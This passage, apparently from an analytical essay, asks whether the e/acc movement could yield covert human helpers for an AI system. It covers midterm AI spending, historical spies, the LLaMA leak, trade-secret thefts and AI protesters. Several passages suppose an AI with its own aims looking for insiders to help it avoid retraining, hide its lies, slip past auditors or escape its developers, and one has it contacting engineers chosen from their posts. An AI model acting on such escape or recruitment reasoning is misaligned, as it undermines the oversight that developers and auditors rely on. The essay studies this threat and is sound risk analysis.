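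AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, but not all of it to promote acceleration. Public First, a rival network to Leading the Future with substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. The two fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

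*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest amount in those races, $4.8 million, went to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

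White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found the day after the election that the cryptocurrency and AI industries' side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, but cryptocurrency groups had provided about $170 million of the $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that claims of success can also mislead. The main cryptocurrency network boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races, but it had won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

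Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger over data centers helped them. It may have, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. It is clearer that the accelerationists' money bought them little. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Three years earlier, the columnist Ezra Klein had warned that the contempt of writers like Andreessen for the rest of society "will turn people against the politics and policies of growth." Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, quoted the warning in an article about Beff Jezos.

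### How secure the alliance is

Most Americans don't agree with Trump about the danger. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63 percent said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen percent of Trump's voters thought this was almost certain, the same share as among his opponent's voters. In another survey, 60 percent wanted to slow AI development to make sure it was safe, even if China got ahead.

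Forlini writes that fear seems to have grown since officials began attacking effective altruism. A single poll can't show that fear grew, and Coxon's warning and the companies' own statements, which came at the same time as the attacks, may have raised it too. People also tend to say yes when a survey asks if they want safety. Fewer might have agreed to slow down if the second survey had said it would mean losing a war or a job.

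More important for the alliance, AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters cared about, according to polling cited by Hashim and colleagues. A president can ignore a majority that votes on other issues, and Trump had reasons to do so. His advisers feared losing ground to China, and AI shares were holding up the stock market.

Other Republicans were less free to support AI. Senator Susan Collins spoke of balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate, said "we must slow down development of AI." In Colorado, a political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers. Trump's own strategists evidently thought opposing AI would win votes.

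The alliance seems fairly safe while Trump is president but rather fragile after that. Basu observes that the accelerationists have tied themselves unusually closely to one man. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills until January 2029. His successor, from either party, will face voters who are afraid of AI and may care more about it by then. A serious AI accident could weaken the alliance sooner.

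### Does power make secrecy unnecessary?

People with this much influence don't seem to need secret helpers. In the spring of 2026, Sacks and the industry's leaders helped turn a 90-day review into a voluntary one of up to 30 days, which could save a company two months on every major model. They did this by arguing with officials, and risked only losing the argument. An engineer who broke the law for the cause would probably save his company a week at most. He also benefits from their lobbying without doing anything, so the free-rider problem is worse for a cause with rich patrons than for a poor one.

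This is a good argument about e/acc's public aims, but it doesn't apply to aims that no patron shares. No lobbyist is asking Congress to let an AI system avoid retraining or hide its lies, and the memo about effective altruism suggests how Trump's White House would receive such a request. Someone who wanted these things could not get them through Andreessen's money or Sacks's phone calls. If an AI system with aims of its own ever looked for helpers, the movement's lawful influence could not replace them.

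People have sometimes acted in secret for a cause even when it had powerful allies. Many of the Americans who spied for Moscow did so during the Second World War, when the two countries were allies and a friendly administration was sending the Soviet Union tanks and trucks. They spied because they wanted to give the Soviets more than the alliance allowed.

The Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s is closer to the accelerationists' position. President Reagan supported the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and rich Americans gave the Contras money. In 1984 Congress banned the US government from helping them fight. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the White House staff, secretly kept them supplied anyway, partly with profits from selling weapons to Iran. A court convicted him of three felonies, but appeals judges later threw out the convictions, and the next president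 pardoned six other people involved.

The president sympathized with North, but Congress had banned aid to the Contras through spending bills, which presidents find hard to veto. Washington will be similarly divided from January, with a Democratic Congress and a president who wants AI to advance quickly, and Congress could try to limit AI the same way. An official or contractor who felt sure of the president's support might then secretly help a company evade the limits. He would risk less than someone who served an AI system, because he could name his employer and might hope for a pardon.

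Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's figures in Bot Mutiny. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the rules on disclosing who receives political spending. Nobody is known to have risked prison for it, but the case shows that people with lawful means of supporting a cause may still prefer to hide how they use them.

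### Could the alliance itself produce helpers?

The alliance has given accelerationists access to government. Investors in Sacks's circle recommend ideas and people to the White House, and Andreessen can advise the president in person. But members of a public council are poorly placed to serve a cause in secret, because they are famous, reporters watch what they say, and they would lose a great deal if caught. An unknown engineer with the right passwords would be more useful to an AI system trying to escape its developers.

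The White House accord may matter more, because it will create new jobs of that kind. Safety staff and outside auditors will need to see how companies test and contain their models. A dishonest auditor could hide an AI system's misconduct, but an honest one could expose someone at the company who was already helping the system. Companies will presumably hire cautious auditors.

Success also changes who joins. In the earlier example, the expected number of willing people was one, based on a guess that 1 in 1,000 label-holders with useful access would serve in secret. If the alliance doubled the share of label-holders with access but attracted so many careerists that only 1 in 2,000 of those with access were willing, the expected number would still be one. A fashionable cause may therefore gain insiders without gaining more people willing to serve in secret.

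Greater access also gives people more to lose, which can make them either less or more willing to take risks. Extropic could receive up to $75 million if it stays on good terms with the Commerce Department, so its managers have much more to lose from a scandal than they did in 2023. But they would also lose more if the government turned against the industry, and people sometimes take larger risks to keep what they have than they would have taken to get it.

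The greatest danger may come from disappointment. In 1962 the sociologist James Davies argued that people are most likely to revolt when a long improvement suddenly reverses, because their hopes have risen and they feel robbed. His theory is hard to test, since researchers rarely know what people expected. David Snyder and Charles Tilly found that hardship did not predict collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

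France offers one case that supports Davies. In 1958 French officers in Algeria helped return Charles de Gaulle to power because they believed he would keep Algeria French. When he moved toward granting independence, some of them tried to overthrow him. Others joined a secret army, the OAS, which killed well over a thousand people and tried to assassinate him. They had weapons, training and comrades, and they felt betrayed by a man they had helped bring to power.

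Accelerationists who felt betrayed by a president would have less to be bitter about than the French officers in Algeria did. Those officers had watched their men die for the territory, and about a million European settlers stood to lose their homes. An investor whose side loses an election loses money, and he can hire lobbyists who know the winners. Musk took Amodei's side within a day or so of Amodei's essay and lost nothing by it. Most of the accelerationists' patrons could leave the alliance just as easily.

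The investors' followers might find restrictions on AI harder to accept. For example, an engineer might have joined an AI laboratory in 2025 because he believed the founders' post, and since then have heard the president call every danger a hoax. If Congress restricted his work in 2029 and the investors he admired accepted the restrictions, he could feel that cowards had abandoned the cause. He would have a grievance and access to the laboratory, but no patron left to act for him. He could still quit, move abroad or campaign against the law, though the accelerationists' recent elections suggest that campaigning might achieve little.

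## What technologists have risked for their causes

English-language news reports and prosecutors' announcements up to December 2026 name no e/acc adherent who leaked a secret, stole a model, broke the law or accepted ruin for the movement. These sources would miss some cases, because companies often dismiss people quietly, courts seal some files, and a reporter who covers a theft may never find out what the thief posted under a false name.

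This lack of known cases is stronger evidence against there being many willing people than against there being one. Suppose e/acc had one person willing to commit a serious crime for it, with a one-in-ten chance each year that he would act and get caught. The chance of seeing no case after four and a half years would be 62 percent, but with ten such people it would be under 1 percent.

### The LLaMA leak

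The obvious candidate for a secret helper of e/acc is whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA models in 2023, a leak the movement's founders welcomed. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest versions on 4chan's technology board about a week after Meta announced the models in February.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, so the motive is unknown. The files appeared in a long-running thread for chatbot enthusiasts, which fits a hobbyist who wanted to run a model at home at least as well as it fits a believer in acceleration. The leaker must have had access, either as an approved researcher or through one, and risked a lawsuit and perhaps an academic career, though the leak took only one evening.

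Others then spread the model openly. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher, posted examples of its output and released a script that made it easier to download. When The Verge asked if he had got the files from 4chan, he said he had downloaded them from Facebook, according to a transcript he published as shawwn. Meta used a copyright notice to get the script removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. The company is not known to have sued anyone over the original leak, and no prosecutor has announced charges.

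The leak caused alarm. A security researcher told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all," since most of the public still lacked the model but every malicious actor who wanted it could get it. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model (Hawley, 2023). Meta had already said it would not give up open research (Fortune, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, 2023), and in July it released the next version free for most commercial uses. A person imprisoned for the leak would therefore have given the public access to a Meta model about five months sooner.

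### Secrets stolen from AI companies

The people known to have stolen AI secrets from American companies mostly wanted to get ahead in business. Among them, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used the methods most like those of a covert agent. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers into the notes app on his work laptop, turning them into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Meanwhile, he agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work while he was in China.

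In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required the jury to find that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He had written that he wanted to help China catch up in computing power, but he wrote this when applying to a Shanghai government program for support. He had also told investors that his company could copy Google's system and improve on it. He had access and could deceive his colleagues for months, but he was mainly serving himself.

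In 2015 Anthony Levandowski set up Way of the Future, a church whose stated purpose was to bring about and worship a god based on artificial intelligence. Around the end of that year, before leaving Google's self-driving car project, he downloaded thousands of its files. He then founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought. In his plea agreement he said he had taken the files for his own benefit, so this theft of AI secrets, years before e/acc existed, was unrelated to his religious aims. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

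Lawsuits involving AI companies show a similar pattern, though they contain only allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model before leaving for OpenAI. The Deep View, a technology newsletter, blames such cases on a job market in which engineers act like free agents because companies treat them that way, and in which Meta has offered pay packages worth $200 million.

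Money is probably a less common motive than court records suggest. To convict someone of ordinary trade-secret theft under federal law, prosecutors must prove that he intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. They therefore look for job offers and business plans, and have little reason to ask about the thief's beliefs. Someone who gave a model away for a cause would be harder to prosecute under that law, and prosecutors might charge him with computer crimes instead.

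### Encryption as a weapon

Technologists who broke rules for a cause, or were accused of it, have usually acted in public. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people send email that only the recipient could read. He was already working on it when, in January 1991, a Senate bill proposed that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read people's messages when legally authorized. The clause was not binding, but Zimmermann feared that a ban on strong encryption would follow. He hurried to finish, missed five mortgage payments and released PGP for free that June.

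Part of PGP's release was done in secret, although Zimmermann's own name was on the program. An acquaintance drove around with a laptop and uploaded copies from pay phones, stopping for only a few minutes at each, so that the program would be all over the country before any court could stop it.

The program soon spread abroad. American law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a license was a crime. Customs agents began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, and sentencing guidelines suggested about four years in prison if he was convicted. He does not seem to have expected this, since he had been racing to get ahead of a future ban. But he kept improving the program and defending it in public, and in 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally carry out of the country and scan.

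In January 1996, prosecutors dropped their investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, without charging him. That year he started a company to sell PGP, and a larger firm bought it in 1997. The government relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption within a few years.

Zimmermann shared effective accelerationists' fear of a government with powers its citizens lack, and he responded by giving everyone his encryption software. He was not an accelerationist himself, and he had already accepted arrest at protests as an anti-nuclear campaigner.

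### Sci-Hub

Alexandra Elbakyan was a 22-year-old programmer in Kazakhstan when she started Sci-Hub in 2011. The site gives away research papers that publishers sell for $30 or more each. It fetches them with the library logins of people at universities and keeps copies for later readers. It now holds more than 80 million papers. Elbakyan has expressed sympathy for communism, while e/acc strongly favors markets, but she and the founders of e/acc agree that knowledge should spread without anyone's permission.

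The publisher Elsevier sued Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub, in New York in 2015. She did not hire a lawyer, but wrote to the judge under her own name, explaining that as a student she could not have afforded the papers she needed. In 2017 the court awarded Elsevier $15 million, the maximum of $150,000 for each of 100 sample papers, and later that year another court awarded $4.8 million to the American Chemical Society.

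Elbakyan lives in Russia and has not paid the US court judgments against her. She cannot safely visit the United States, although no criminal charge against her is public. In 2019 the Washington Post reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether she worked with Russian military intelligence, which she denied. Nobody has shown that she secretly worked for anyone.

She has compromised once, when publishers sued in India, where she hoped a court might declare the site legal. She promised to stop adding new papers while the case went on. In August 2025 the Delhi High Court found that she had broken this promise and ordered internet providers to block Sci-Hub. The site still runs elsewhere. She has kept it going for fifteen years, far longer than most of Herbig's spies lasted, partly because she lives where American courts cannot reach her.

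The Swiss hacker maia arson crimew has had similar protection. She has leaked source code from Intel and belonged to a group that got into more than 150,000 security cameras. An American grand jury indicted her in 2021, but Switzerland does not extradite its citizens against their will.

### Tornado Cash

Payments in most cryptocurrencies are public, so anyone who learns which account is yours can see everything you do with it. Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, hides the link between a user's old account and a new one. Users each put the same amount into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new account by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. If a thousand people have deposited the same sum, an outsider who knows nothing else has a one in a thousand chance of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from.

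North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, to launder stolen money, and the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of its three main developers, two days later. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He left prison in February 2025 with an electronic tag while he appealed.

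American agents arrested a second developer, Roman Storm, in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on charges of laundering money and evading sanctions. He asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and the case was still in the courts in early 2026. The third developer, Roman Semenov, faces the same charges and remains free abroad. The sanctions had ended by early 2026, because an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block software that nobody owns.

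The developers worked under their own names, took investors' money and held tokens whose value rose with the project, so it is hard to separate their belief in the cause from their interest in profit. They probably did not expect prison. In 2019 the Treasury's financial crimes office had said that people who only supply software for anonymous payments are not money transmitters. Storm nevertheless went to trial when he could have sought a plea deal. The makers of a similar tool, Samourai Wallet, pleaded guilty in 2025 and received prison sentences of five and four years.

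Supporters, including Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, gave generously to the developers' legal defense. Someone facing charges for secretly serving an AI system could not count on similar support.

### Arrests among AI's opponents

People who want to stop AI have a longer record of arrests than people who want to speed it up, although some of their groups are tiny. On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

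One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, went on trial in 2026. She could have received up to a year in jail but guessed she would get about 30 days. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last* quotes her telling reporters before the trial, "I'm willing to accept the consequences." Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defense for people who break a law to prevent something worse, and had tried to make Sam Altman testify.

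A jury convicted her in June on four misdemeanor charges, though the judge dismissed one of them over free-speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail and required her to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service (Gazetteer SF, *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She began her sentence on August 14, saying she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm," according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). She is probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI, as Democracy Now! noted in its interview with her, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

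In KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Kaufmyn speaks of a credible risk that humanity will die out within one to three years. A week in jail looks minor by comparison. But the prospect of jail still deters most people, since only about 20 supporters came to each of her press conferences.

Guido Reichstadter, the group's best-known activist, has gone further. In 2025 he refused food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that in 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion decision. Like many of the Freedom Summer volunteers, he had taken smaller risks first. He seems to bring the same willingness to take risks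 to each cause he adopts, so the anti-AI movement isn't solely responsible for it.

Younger people have since joined in. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 that ended with the arrest of 13 students.

### A ban, something to release, and a name to put on it

Zimmermann, Elbakyan and the Tornado Cash developers each had a specific project they could build with a computer and a few friends. Zimmermann and Elbakyan also had a specific rule to defy, or at least expected one. Kaufmyn had nothing to build, but she could protest by chaining a door. People in e/acc have mostly had neither a project like these nor a specific rule to defy. They object to regulation in general, much of which does not exist yet, and what they want to build is either legal or far too expensive for one person.

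The believers also took pride in signing their work. They signed it partly out of prudence, since someone who acts openly can raise money for lawyers and tell his side of the story, and partly because each of them wanted to change what other people thought was acceptable. The people who worked in secret for any length of time, Ding and Levandowski, wanted to profit from what they took, and they could do that only if nobody knew they had taken it.

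That contrast may be partly an illusion, because the record here, like Herbig's, leaves out believers who kept their secret. The person who leaked LLaMA may have been one of them.

### What a halt to AI training would change

A legal halt to large training runs would give accelerationists the specific ban they now lack. An engineer who feared a halt might act before it became law, as soon as a serious bill appeared, while he still had access and the penalties were unclear. Zimmermann similarly rushed out PGP because of a clause that Congress never passed.

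The halt would be less likely to leave people with something they could build in secret. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 specialized chips for about three weeks, and leading models now take far more computing. A secret run would need a data center, a great deal of electricity and many people who all kept quiet. If each person had a 2 percent chance of talking in a given year, three people would have a 94 percent chance of keeping the secret for that year, and a hundred people would have a 13 percent chance.

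Releasing an existing model is much easier than training a new one. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap hard drive. Newer models are bigger but still far easier to copy than to train. An engineer who wanted to defy a halt would therefore be more likely to leak their lab's last model than to help train another.

A halt would also make that leak more valuable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best downloadable ones, so a leaker now gives the public something it would probably get within half a year anyway. If all large training stopped, the gap might never close, and a leak could give people something they would otherwise never have. The same essay says some proposed AI rules would end open models, though supporters of those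 rules regard this as collateral damage. One person could break a rule against publishing weights in an afternoon, which would make it more like the law Zimmermann faced than a rule against training would be.

It is harder to guess whether the leaker would sign his name. Storm's conviction and Pertsev's sentence are reasons not to, and an engineer with a family in California cannot easily live as Elbakyan does. He could post the files anonymously, as llamanon did, and still feel that he had served the cause.

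### From open defiance to secret service

Open defiance shows some of the qualities that covert service requires. Kaufmyn acted from belief, knew roughly what consequences she would face, and did not back down, which might impress a recruiter looking for steadiness. According to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), she maintained that she was "not the one that should be in jail."

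But she went to jail to be heard, and she would have had no reason to do the same thing in secret. Arrests also take away access. An AI laboratory is unlikely to hire someone convicted of chaining a laboratory's door, and Kaufmyn is not even allowed to stand outside this one. She also served only a week, while each of Ding's espionage counts carries up to 15 years.

Soviet recruiters avoided the loss of access by approaching sympathizers early and telling them to hide their views. Kim Philby had helped communists escape from the police in Vienna before a recruiter in London told him to drop his left-wing friends. He then joined a society friendly to Nazi Germany. His open activism was good evidence of what he would do in secret, but he also had a patient organization to direct him, which e/acc lacks. An AI system might try something similar by approaching engineers chosen based on their posts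 and telling them to delete the e/acc label.

In October 1944, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, secretly offered what he knew to the Soviet Union. He took no pay, and later said he had feared what would happen if America alone had the bomb. An opponent of central control might be tempted to do the same. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he did not confess, and prosecutors never charged him because the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret. The public learned of his spying in the mid-1990s.

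| | Acted from belief | Useful access | In secret | How long | When caught or accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann | Yes | Needed none | No | Years | Stood firm |
| Elbakyan | Yes | Other people's logins | No | Since 2011 | Stood firm, from abroad |
| Storm | Partly | Needed none | No | Years | Went to trial |
| LLaMA leaker | Unknown | Yes | Yes | One upload | Never identified |
| Levandowski | No | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Pleaded guilty |
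| Ding | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | About a year | Went to trial |
| Kaufmyn | Yes | No | No | More than a year | Stood firm |
| Hall | Yes | Yes | Yes | About a year | Stood firm |

Only Hall clearly combined belief, access, secrecy and steadiness, and even he is not known to have spied for as long as Montes or Philby. He also spied when Moscow was an ally in the war against Hitler. He would have gone to prison at once if he had published the bomb's design, so he gave what he knew to one government. Today, an engineer who feared a monopoly could put a model on BitTorrent overnight without serving any government.
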